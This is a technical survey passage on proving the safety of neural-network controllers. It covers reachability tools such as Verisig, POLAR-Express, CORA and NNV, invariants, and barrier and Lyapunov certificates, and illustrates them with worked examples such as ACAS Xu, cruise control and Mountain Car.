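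The aircraft's motion is linear in suitable variables. At a constant turn rate, the positions and velocities after one second are a fixed matrix times their present values, so earlier states can be calculated from later ones without approximation. Bak and Tran start from all possible collisions, divided into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, keep only the grid cells in which the network would have given the required advisory, and repeat. If they reach a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, they have found an encounter that ends in a collision.

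A collision in the rounded system might not occur in the real one, so they replay each one from the same start without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again. In principle, this ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision, and for the full operating range it ended with real collisions.

The method can be fast when the system is safe. The proof for an aircraft that flies at 1,000 feet per second or more took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved safety for the larger ACAS Xu networks in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time. Comparing this with the earlier method's 227 hours somewhat overstates the advantage of their method, which covers only the rounded system, while the earlier method can also allow for imprecise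 turns and pilot delay.

One of the collisions shows a kind of fault that checking the network alone can miss. In the 159-second encounter, the system switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the aircraft meet. At that moment the intruder is almost directly behind, and its bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, and the encounter has barely changed, but the network's bearing input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision.

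## Computing reachable sets with hybrid-system tools

Hybrid-system tools work directly with a plant's differential equations, whereas an SMT solver usually requires an engineer to convert them into a rule for one time step. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches. A loop with a neural controller is a hybrid system because the plant moves smoothly during each control period and the network changes the action between periods. A hybrid-system tool computes an over-approximation of the reachable set and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set, rather than searching for a single bad run.

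### The basic loop

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most of these tools follow. The procedure starts with the initial set and repeats three steps for each control period.

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states. The bounds must contain every action the network might choose.
2. Carry the current set through the plant's differential equation for one control period, allowing for every action within the bounds.
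3. Take the set of states at the end of the period as the new current set.

During step 2, the tool has to cover every moment of the period, because a violation could begin and end between two actions. It divides the period into short time steps and for each one computes a set, called a flowpipe, that contains the plant's state throughout that step. With time steps of 0.005 seconds, the adaptive cruise control benchmark needs 20 flowpipes per control period and 1,000 for its five-second horizon. If none of them overlaps the unsafe set, the tool has proved safety for the whole five seconds.

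A tool can bound a system's state over time without solving its differential equation. For example, suppose dx/dt = −x, x starts between 0.9 and 1, and the time step is 0.1. The tool starts from trial bounds, here 0.8 and 1. If x stays within them, its rate of change lies between −1 and −0.8, so x falls by at most 0.1 during the step and never rises. It therefore stays between 0.8 and 1, which confirms the trial bounds. Since x also falls by at least 0.08, it ends the step between 0.8 and 0.92. The exact range is 0.814 to 0.905. Practical tools replace the constant bounds with polynomials in time, which fit much more closely.

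### How Verisig turns a network into a hybrid system

Flow* and dReach, two tools for analysing hybrid systems, take differential equations and switching rules as input, but not neural networks. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) showed how to write a sigmoid network in those terms.

The sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) has the derivative

s'(z) = e^−z/(1 + e^−z)² = s(z)(1 − s(z)).

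Now fix a unit's input x and introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1. Let g(t) = s(tx). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x g(1 − g), with g(0) = s(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = s(x).

So a tool can find the unit's output by starting g at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of time. The equation has only products, with no exponential. For x = 2, g starts to rise at a rate of 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5 and reaches 0.881 at t = 1. If x can be anything from 1 to 2, the reachable set of g at t = 1 is [0.731, 0.881], which is exactly the range of the unit's output. The same approach works for tanh, another S-shaped function, because its derivative is 1 − tanh², but it does not work for ReLU, which has a kink.

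To represent a whole network, the hybrid system needs one mode for each layer, plus one to set up the first layer. A mode is a period during which one set of differential equations applies. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, y1 between 2 and 3 and y2 between 1 and 2, and two sigmoid units. The units receive 0.3y1 + 0.2y2 + 0.1 and 0.1y1 + 0.5y2 + 0.2, and the network outputs three times the first unit's value plus five times the second's.

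When y1 = 2 and y2 = 1, both sums are 0.9. The hybrid system stores these sums, sets both g's to 0.5 and lets them grow for one unit of artificial time, after which each is 0.711. It then switches to the output mode and sets u = 3 · 0.711 + 5 · 0.711 = 5.69. With a second hidden layer, the switch would instead compute that layer's sums, return the g's to 0.5 and reset the artificial time to 0. All the weights are positive, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output, 5.69, and the largest inputs give the largest, 6.49. The reachable set of u is therefore [5.69, 6.49].

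To close the loop, the engineer connects these modes to those of the plant. At the end of each control period, the plant's clock stops while the artificial time runs through the layers, and then the plant continues with the new action. A network with L layers of N units adds L + 1 modes and 2N variables, and the same tool analyses the combined system.

### What an algorithm can decide in principle

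A problem is decidable if some algorithm always solves it correctly in finite time. Reachability in nonlinear hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so Ivanov and colleagues examined the narrower problem of whether a sigmoid network by itself can map inputs in a given set to outputs outside another. If polynomials describe both sets, the only obstacle to deciding this is the exponential in the sigmoid, because the logician Alfred Tarski's procedure decides every formula with polynomial constraints.

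With one hidden layer, a substitution removes the exponential. A unit with the input 3y1 + 2y2 contains the term e^(−3y1 − 2y2). Substituting z1 = e^−y1 and z2 = e^−y2 turns this term into the polynomial z1³ · z2². The problem is therefore decidable for one hidden layer if each input lies in an interval, the weights are rational, and certain exponentials of the biases and interval endpoints are also rational.

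The substitution fails for a second hidden layer because the outputs of the first layer's sigmoids appear inside another exponential. The verification problem for deeper networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. It is also decidable if every constraint may be off by a small delta, which is the relaxation dReal uses. dReach offers this guarantee for hybrid systems.

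These results had little influence on the choice of tool. In the experiments, dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables, so Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*, which is not guaranteed to settle every case but can handle a few hundred variables.

### Two case studies

The first case study is Mountain Car, the problem of the underpowered car on a hill from the first section. At each step, the position p and velocity v change according to

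p' = p + v,
v' = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the action u lies between −1 and 1. Full throttle changes the velocity by 0.0015 per step and gravity by up to 0.0025, so the car can't simply drive up. It earns a reward of 100 at the top and loses 0.1u² at every step on the way. By convention, a controller has solved the task if its average reward over 100 random starts is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove the stronger property that every start between −0.6 and −0.4 earns at least 90.

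The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units. The starting positions were divided into 13 intervals because the network's behavior varies so much with position that a single computed set would grow too large. Verisig with Flow* verified 12 of these, covering every start from −0.59 to −0.4, in 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. The car also reached the top within 112 steps from all of these starts. The proof failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulated run from −0.6 earned only 88. A controller with such a flaw can easily pass the usual test because the test measures an average.

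In the second case study, a quadrotor drone follows a planned path past obstacles and must stay within 0.32 metres of it for 30 control steps. It starts up to 0.05 metres off the path in each of two directions. Ivanov and colleagues divided this square of starting positions into 16 smaller squares and verified the controller for all of them. Each square took 11 to 59 minutes, and the total was seven and a half hours.

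The form of the controller's output caused more difficulty than the plant's six state variables. The network had two hidden layers of 20 tanh units, and its output was one of eight fixed combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. When states in the current set lead to different combinations, the tool has to follow each combination separately, so the number of branches can grow exponentially over 30 steps.

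### How slack accumulates from step to step

Each pass through the basic loop starts from the previous over-approximation, so any excess in one step carries into the next. The example from the first section, x' = x + u with u = −0.5x, shows how quickly this can ruin a result. The state halves at every step, so if it starts in [−1, 1], its absolute value is at most 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 after five steps.

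Plain intervals don't include the link between u and x, so they widen by 50% at every step. After five steps they reach ±7.59, about 243 times too wide.

Linear bounds on each ReLU unit keep some of this link. If the lower bound is a flat line, a start in [−1, 1] leads back to [−1, 1], so the set never grows or shrinks. A lower bound of slope 1 gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

Splitting the initial set at zero also gives the exact range for any slope, because neither half contains the kink. The halves lead to [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5].

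| Method | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | ±1.5 | ±7.59 |
| Linear bounds, flat lower line | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds, lower line of slope 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.031 |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.031 |
| True reachable set | ±0.5 | ±0.031 |

When a plant has several state variables, the wrapping effect adds further slack. Suppose the state consists of a position and a velocity, both between −1 and 1, and the plant oscillates so that each step rotates this square of states by 45 degrees about its centre. After one step the square stands on a corner. A tool that stores only a range for each variable has to wrap it in an upright square, which extends to ±1.41. Rotating and wrapping this larger square in the next step gives ±2. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed set extends to ±16.

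The tool can fix this by multiplying the eight rotations together before wrapping. Their product leaves every point where it was, so applying it to the original square gives the exact answer.

### Taylor models

A tool avoids much of this slack if its description of a set preserves the links between variables. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. Flow* uses Taylor models to describe the plant's state as a function of time and the initial state. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) extended Taylor models to the network, so that Verisig no longer had to follow a differential equation for every unit.

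In one of their worked examples, a sigmoid unit's input z lies between 0.094 and 0.277, with its midpoint at c = 0.1854. Near c, the sigmoid is almost a parabola:

s(z) ≈ s(c) + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

A bound on the third derivative shows that the error is less than 0.00002 anywhere in this interval, while the unit's output varies by about 0.045. The tool substitutes the polynomial for z into the parabola, adds the error to the remainder and moves to the next layer. The final action is a polynomial in the initial state, with a remainder that covers all the errors.

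This change made Verisig roughly ten times as fast on most problems. Most of the Mountain Car intervals took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. For cruise control, each of 20 ranges for the lead car's position took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a small racing car that steers round a corner using 21 LiDAR distances. Each of 40 starting intervals took less than an hour, while some of them took more than a day with the original method.

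Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues then worked on the remainders in *Verisig 2.0*, using preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Preconditioning changes coordinates so that a box fits the set more closely. Shrink wrapping moves the remainder into the polynomial part, where later steps can track it. The tool also divides the network calculation among several processors.

All versions of Verisig require smooth activation functions, because Taylor's theorem relies on derivatives. POLAR-Express avoids this restriction by using Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU(z) on [−1, 1], the first-order Bernstein polynomial is the line 0.5z + 0.5. This line is between 0 and 0.5 above the ReLU, so the tool lowers it by 0.25 and sets the remainder to ±0.25.

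In the small example, this gives

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25,
ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25,

and therefore u = −0.5x ± 0.25. The polynomial part is exactly right, and only the remainder contains slack. The next state is 0.5x ± 0.25, which lies within ±0.75, and after five steps the range is about ±0.24. Well-chosen linear bounds do better on this loop. The advantage of Taylor models is that they also describe curved plants and link the current state to the initial state over many steps.

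The remainders are still intervals, so the wrapping effect enlarges them as they pass through the network's weight matrices. POLAR-Express therefore stores each remainder together with the matrices still to be applied to it and computes the resulting interval only at the end.

### Other ways to represent a set

A zonotope is a simpler set that preserves linear relationships between variables. It consists of a centre and several directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the small example, x = a and u = −0.5a share the coefficient a, so x + u = 0.5a. A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, so it approximates curved or lopsided sets poorly.

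CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients may be squared or multiplied together. With one coefficient a, the points (a, a²) form a curve that no ordinary zonotope can match. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies these sets to networks alone and to closed loops. Wang and colleagues note that the coefficients of a polynomial zonotope, unlike the variables in a Taylor model, are not the variables of the initial state, so the set does not show which initial state leads to which later state.

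NNV, another verification tool, uses star sets. A star set also combines directions, but its coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints, such as a ≥ 0. This suits ReLU networks because a tool can cut the set wherever a unit switches between active and inactive, which gives the network's exact outputs as a collection of star sets. For smooth activation functions, star sets give only an over-approximation.

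NNV passes the network's output set to CORA, which computes the plant's motion, and converting between different kinds of set can lose information. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues compared NNV with the Taylor-model version of Verisig on cruise control with a tanh network. Verisig took 50% to 100% longer, but NNV's reachable sets were more than three times as large at the end of the run with the narrowest starting range. They consider the repeated switching between kinds of set the likely cause of the larger sets.

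JuliaReach also switches between zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), which describes its method, introduces "structured zonotopes", whose restricted form lets the tool convert them soundly to Taylor models and back. The paper reports the first successful analysis of every problem in an annual competition for such systems.

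*CROWN-Reach*, developed at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The bounds come from the same family of methods as alpha-beta-CROWN, and CROWN-Reach extends these methods to work with Taylor models. A simpler combination would reduce the bounds to a fixed range for each action before the plant calculation, and so lose the link between action and state.

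### A head-to-head comparison from 2023

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives on the same six-core computer. The main test had 29 problems, which covered six small plants with four networks each and five other plants with one network each. For each problem, they tuned the tools to produce similar reachable sets where possible, then compared running times. If a tool could not settle a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they could find.

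The table below counts the problems that each tool either verified or refuted, out of those it could accept as input. (A computed set can refute a reach property if it lies wholly outside the goal set at the required time.)

| Tool | Set representation | Problems settled | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | 29 of 29 | verified, 2.8 s |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | 25 of 28 | verified, 3.7 s |
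| JuliaReach | zonotopes and Taylor models | 18 of 28 | unknown, 30 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | 13 of 17 | verified, 1,980 s |
| RINO | intervals and interval Taylor series | 12 of 17 | verified, 10 s |
| alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow* | intervals and Taylor models | 2 of 29 | unknown, 1,806 s |
| NNV | star sets | 0 of 29 | unknown, 40 s |

Alpha-beta-CROWN computes tight bounds on a network's output, but in this combination Flow* received them only as intervals, which lose the link between the action and the state. The resulting overestimate grew from one control period to the next, and the larger sets also slowed the plant calculation.

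The hardest problem was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network of three layers with 64 units each. Only POLAR-Express verified it, in just under nine minutes. Verisig 2.0 ran for almost five hours without completing the first control step. But CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on an attitude control problem with six variables, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 8.6.

A separate test used one of the 16 starting squares from Verisig's quadrotor study. POLAR-Express verified it in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 961 seconds. The original Verisig took 1,837 seconds in 2019, on a different machine.

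Wang and colleagues built the winning tool and chose the settings for the other tools, whose developers might have obtained better results. They also timed JuliaReach on its first run, while its developers normally report a second run after a warm-up. The results are also out of date, since by the 2026 competition JuliaReach, like CORA, had verified the cruise control benchmark.

On the 12-variable quadrotor, some simulated runs left the sets CORA computed, which should be impossible for an over-approximation. CORA's sets also differed from those of the other tools on one of the small plants, which accounts for three of CORA's 25 results. Wang and colleagues call these soundness issues. With any tool of this kind, a proof depends on the program and on how the user sets up the problem, even if the method is sound on paper. Comparing the computed sets with simulated runs takes little effort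 and can expose such an error, though it cannot rule one out.

### What to do when the result is "unknown"

After an "unknown", the engineer can split the initial set, compute tighter bounds, raise the order of the polynomials, or search for a violation.

Splitting the initial set is the most general remedy. It works even with plain intervals, because the controller's actions vary little within a small piece. In the small example, one interval gives ±1.5 after a single step, 20 pieces give ±0.55 and 200 pieces give ±0.505. After five steps, 20 pieces give ±0.41 and 200 give ±0.07, which is still more than twice the true range. One well-placed cut can tighten the result far more than many cuts elsewhere. With linear bounds, a single cut at zero gives the exact range in the small example, but a cut at 0.5 leaves the kink inside the left-hand piece.

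The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of six variables produces 64 pieces, and halving them again produces 4,096. Several machines can work on the pieces at the same time, but the total work is the same. In the 2020 cruise control study, the 20 pieces took about eight hours with Taylor models and would have taken more than a week with the original Verisig.

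It is therefore worth splitting only the variables that add the most slack to the computed sets. Ivanov and colleagues found that uncertainty about speed enlarged the computed sets much more than uncertainty about position, although the true sets hardly changed. They had split only the lead car's position, and they suggest that a less uniform division would work better. They chose their divisions by hand and left an automatic procedure to future work.

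Tighter bounds on the network or the plant can make some of these splits unnecessary. To tighten them, the tool can search for better slopes, treat both phases of a ReLU unit separately, or take shorter time steps. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computation for the plant, and each unit whose phases are separated can double the number of cases. Storing remainders with their matrices, as POLAR-Express does, makes the running time grow quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly.

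But shorter time steps do not help much if the over-approximation has another source. In the cruise control comparison, NNV used steps of 0.001 seconds, one-fifth as long as Verisig's, and Ivanov and colleagues found no settings that made NNV's reachable sets significantly tighter.

Raising the order of a Taylor model works best for smooth functions. In the sigmoid example above, a straight line has an error of up to 0.00014, and the parabola reduces this by a factor of about nine. Higher orders also add terms to every polynomial. A full polynomial in six variables has 28 terms at order 2 and 210 at order 4, and one in 12 variables has 1,820 at order 4.

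Raising the order reduces the error much less when the activation function has a kink. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the remainder in POLAR-Express falls from ±0.25 at order 1 to ±0.125 at order 2, but is still ±0.094 at order 4. Splitting the interval at the kink removes the error.

None of these refinements can prove a false property, so it makes sense to search for a violation first, as CORA does with its simulated runs. CROWN-Reach also includes a program that samples runs. A failed proof can narrow the search, because the tool has already ruled out violations from the pieces it has verified. In the Mountain Car study, that left an interval 0.01 wide, and a run from its left end, −0.6, violated the property. Ivanov and colleagues then restricted the property to starts from −0.59 upwards. The run from −0.6 did not show how many other starts in the interval also earn less than 90.

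## Proving safety for unlimited time

The proofs in the last two sections end at a horizon, such as five seconds for cruise control or 30 control steps for the quadrotor. They don't rule out a failure just after the horizon. The plain cruise control from the first section, for example, satisfied its specification for five seconds and violated it by the seventh. A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, and a 40-second proof doesn't cover second 41.

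An invariant removes the limit. It is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, and it proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains the whole initial set.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in the set, one step of the loop leads back into the set, whatever the disturbance.

The system starts in the set, so by the third condition it is still there after one step, then after two, and so on forever. The proof covers only a single step, so its size doesn't depend on the time horizon. The unmarked regions in Sun and colleagues' map of a robot's floor plan form an invariant of this kind.

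The set of all safe states is usually not an invariant. Two cars are safe while the gap between them is greater than zero, but a car one metre behind another and closing at 30 metres per second meets that condition and will still crash. An invariant for this system must also account for speed.

### A safe loop that comes out "unknown"

Suppose the small example has a disturbance d of magnitude at most 0.1 at every step, so that x' = 0.5x + d, and the unsafe set is again |x| > 1.2. From [−1, 1], the loop can reach exactly [−0.6, 0.6] in one step. This interval lies inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is an invariant and the loop is safe forever.

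A tool that bounds the network loosely can miss this. Linear bounds with a flat lower line, as in the last section, take [−1, 1] to [−1, 1] without the disturbance and to [−1.1, 1.1] with it. The second interval extends beyond the candidate set, so the tool reports "unknown" for a safe controller. A larger candidate doesn't help, because these bounds widen every interval [−r, r] by 0.1 on each side. They can still prove safety for two steps but not three, since they give ±1.1, ±1.2 and then ±1.3. A lower line of slope 1 gives the exact interval, ±0.6, which lies inside the candidate set and so proves safety for all time.

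### Checking the network and the plant separately

The third condition is usually the hardest to check, because it involves the network and the plant together. General SMT solvers struggle with the network, and network verifiers often can't express the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split the condition in two with an intermediate formula they call a bridge:

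(state in the invariant) and (network's equations) imply the bridge,
(bridge) and (plant's equations) imply (next state in the invariant).

A network verifier handles the first part, and the SMT solver Z3 handles the second. The bridge between the two parts has to link actions to states, or it would reintroduce the imprecision of plain intervals.

Zhou and Tripakis therefore cut the invariant into pieces and record a range of actions for each. If a piece fails, they halve it along every dimension. Here is how this works on [−1, 1]:

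| Piece | Actions | Possible next states | Inside [−1, 1]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.6 to 1.6 | no |
| [0, 1] | −0.5 to 0 | −0.6 to 1.1 | no |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.5 to −0.25 | −0.1 to 0.85 | yes |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.25 to 0 | −0.35 to 0.6 | yes |

The negative half mirrors the positive half, so four pieces complete the proof. The method can also refute a candidate set if every state in some piece leaves the set under every action in the recorded range. But in general, it may keep splitting pieces forever.

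The experiments used a point that moves through a two-dimensional maze. The network takes the point's position as input and outputs its horizontal and vertical movement. In a second version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The controllers had two layers of 32 to 1,024 ReLU units each. All the experiments used the same rectangle as the candidate invariant.

The split method settled each of the 18 cases in less than six seconds, confirming the invariant in 17 and refuting it in one. Z3 alone took 52 seconds for the smallest network in the first version and 20 minutes for one with two layers of 56 units, and it timed out after an hour on everything larger. The controller in the refuted case may still be safe, since a different set might be an invariant for it. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the rectangle themselves and left the automatic search for candidate invariants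 to future work.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Boxes describe many invariants poorly, and a function can describe a curved set in one formula. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. In the discrete-time version that Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use, it has to satisfy

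B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the initial set,
B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set,
B(x') ≤ (1 − λ) B(x) for every state x,

where x' is the next state and λ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If B(x) is zero or negative, the third inequality forces B(x') to be zero or negative too. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant that contains the initial set and no unsafe state.

For the small example with its disturbance, B(x) = |x| − 1.1 works with λ = 0.5. It is at most −0.1 on the initial set and more than 0.1 on the unsafe set. After one step, |x'| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so B(x') is at most 0.5|x| − 1, which is below the third inequality's limit of 0.5|x| − 0.55.

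For a plant that moves continuously, the third condition concerns a rate of change. Li and colleagues use a function h with the opposite sign, so that the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0, and require

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0. Here f gives the plant's velocity through its state space, so the left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

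A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target state x*, called an equilibrium. It satisfies

V(x*) = 0,
V(x) > 0 for every other state,
V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

In continuous time, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < −κV(x) replaces the last line. V is like an energy that decreases over time. Without the disturbance, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.5 for the small example, because the state halves at every step. Because V decreases, each set of the form V(x) < ρ is an invariant, so a Lyapunov function can prove safety as well as convergence.

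With the disturbance there can be no Lyapunov function, because the loop doesn't settle and a push at x = 0 moves the state to 0.1. Li and colleagues give a weaker condition, V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(d), where ψ(d) measures the size of the disturbance and is at most ν. The system then stays within V(x) ≤ ρ for any ρ of at least ν/κ. In the small example this threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the value the state approached under a steady push in the first section.

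Zhi and colleagues consider sensor noise instead. If the sensor reading of the state in the small example is off by up to 0.1, the network's action is off by up to 0.05, and so is the next state. The third barrier inequality must then hold for every state and every possible sensor error.

If the search for such a certificate fails, the next step is to look for a function B that bounds the probability of failure. B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set, and does not rise on average from any state outside the unsafe set. The probability of ever entering the unsafe set is then at most the value of B at the start. If B starts at 0.02, at least 98% of runs stay safe forever, because the average of B would have to rise for more than 2% of runs to reach 1. If the bound for unlimited time is too weak to be useful, one can instead compute how fast the probability of safety can fall over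 a finite horizon.

### Searching for a certificate

People can write a barrier certificate by hand for a one-variable loop, but for most plants they need a program to find one. The usual method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), alternates between a learner and a solver. The learner fits a function to the inequalities at a finite number of sample states. The solver looks for any state where the function violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again. The search ends when the solver finds no violation or time runs out.

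For the small example, suppose the learner starts with 0 and 0.5 as samples from the initial set and 1.5 from the unsafe set.

- It proposes B(x) = x − 1.1, which fits all three samples. The solver returns −1.3, an unsafe state where B is negative.
- It proposes B(x) = |x| − 0.9. The solver returns 1, a state in the initial set where B is positive.
- It proposes B(x) = |x| − 1.1. The solver finds no violation, which completes the proof.

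When the controller is fixed, training changes only the certificate, so the procedure is a search for a proof. The states that the solver returns also differ from the counterexamples in earlier sections. The controlled system never reaches −1.3 from its initial set, and the controller does nothing wrong at 1. Both states show only faults in the proposed certificate.

A failed search for a certificate is hard to interpret. If the controller is unsafe, no certificate exists, and the learner will keep proposing functions until time runs out. The same happens if the controller is safe but the learner can't represent a suitable function. Polynomials of a fixed degree may be too rigid, which is one reason many researchers now use a second neural network as the certificate.

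Zhi and colleagues also relax the inequalities to cover several steps ahead instead of one. This reduced verification overhead by 25% on average across their four test systems.

### Posing the question to a network verifier

The solver's part of the search is often the bottleneck, particularly with dReal. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues show how to do this part with alpha-beta-CROWN, which bounds the certificate, the controller and the plant as one function.

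The difficulty is that alpha-beta-CROWN checks inequalities over a box, while the set V(x) < ρ is usually round or irregular. A check that V decreases over the entire box is likely to fail even for a good certificate, because the box includes corners from which the system may escape. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether every x in the box satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and x' is in the box].

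States outside the chosen set satisfy the first part automatically, so they can't invalidate the proof. The proof requires x' to stay in the box because the tool has checked nothing outside it.

In continuous time, the condition contains the gradient of V. The tool computes this gradient with the chain rule, as in neural network training, and bounds it like any other function. The check must also exclude the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are zero and even a small error in the bounds would make the check fail. Li and colleagues therefore check the condition only at states where V is between a small value c1 and a larger value c2, and require that the motion points inward wherever this region meets the edge of the box. The two checks prove that every run starting from V ≤ c2 enters the small set V ≤ c1 in finite time and stays there.

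The tutorial's worked examples use small systems. A reachability example has one state variable and a network with two layers of 16 units, and the main stability example, a Van der Pol oscillator, has two state variables. Li and colleagues say their tool scales much better than dReal, but they give no running times for these examples. Their only timing comparison is for controllers trained together with their certificates.

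### From a safe envelope to a question about the network

For some plants, control engineers have already found an invariant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such results with a method called VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes). The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permissible in each state without choosing among them. If the envelope is safe and the network's actions are always permissible, the network is safe too.

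The proof for the envelope uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix ordinary instructions with differential equations. For cruise control, the statement to prove has the form

initial condition → [(controller; plant)*] gap > 0.

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean that what follows them is true after every possible run, so the statement has no time limit. An engineer proves it with an invariant in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which can prove properties of differential equations without solving them.

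In the cruise control model, the car in front drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, c the speed at which it closes, and b the braking, with a maximum of B (a negative b means acceleration). The controller acts at least every T seconds. The invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ c²/(2B),

which says that there is still room for an emergency stop. Full braking is always permissible. Any other b is permissible if

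p − cT + bT²/2 > (c − bT)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance an emergency stop would require at that point. Another condition covers cases where the gap stops shrinking before T seconds have passed, because the gap is then smallest at some time before T.

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. If the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25, an emergency stop needs a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125, so this state is in the invariant. If the car doesn't brake, the gap after 0.1 seconds is 2.5, which is less than 3.125, so b = 0 is forbidden. Solving the inequality gives b greater than about 21.6.

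A program called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. A tool then checks whether the network's output violates this formula for any state in the invariant. This check involves no differential equation and no time limit, so the tool can do it by examining the network alone. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the closed loop with the network in place of the envelope is safe for unlimited time.

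Unlike the open-loop properties in the first section, this one implies that the loop is safe, because the proof for the envelope already accounts for the plant. However, the network has to follow the envelope at every state in the invariant, including states that the closed loop may never reach, so a network can fail this test and still be safe in use.

### Mosaic

The cruise control formula contains squares and products, and it combines its parts with "and" and "or" in complicated ways. Network verifiers typically accept only linear constraints in a simple standard form. Mosaic, the second half of the method, lets these verifiers check such formulas for piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks.

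1. It encloses each curved constraint between straight-line bounds, calculated with OVERT, and keeps the original constraint for later.
2. It cuts the input space into tiles, so that each tile has one linear question with its own list of forbidden outputs.
3. It gives each question to a network verifier, which returns every region where the network may produce a forbidden output. Within each of these regions, the network is a single linear function.
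4. It replaces the network with that linear function and asks an SMT solver whether the original, curved constraints really fail there.

The last step makes the method complete because it removes false alarms caused by the straight-line bounds. It is also much easier than giving the whole network to the SMT solver. For instance, if the network computes b = 4c − 10p in some region, the solver checks a polynomial inequality in only p and c.

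The tiles prevent repeated work. One of the collision avoidance questions below could split into as many as 39 trillion linear cases, but Mosaic reduces it to about 19,000 questions.

### Results for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained one cruise control network with two layers of 64 ReLU units and another with four. They checked both over gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200 in either direction. The larger network output forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. One crash came from a forbidden action near the state in the example above, with a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25.

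They then trained this network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, their tool, N3V, proved the new network safe for unlimited time except at gaps below 0.08, where they suggest a backup emergency brake. The proof took 124 seconds. The vehicle model is much simpler than the competition benchmark, which includes a braking lead car, delayed acceleration and air drag. If its units are metres and seconds, full braking is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what a car can do.

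Closed-loop tools did poorly on this problem. Teuber and colleagues gave four of them a starting set containing only 0.009% of the states covered by the team's own proof. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, while CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR (a predecessor of POLAR-Express) returned "unknown" in every configuration the team tried. These tools were built for bounded horizons, so the results don't mean they are worse in general.

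Teuber and colleagues tried to prove the invariant itself with NNV. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out the states nearest to it, where a bad action is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV reported that the original network was safe over a range of gaps where it was known to be unsafe.

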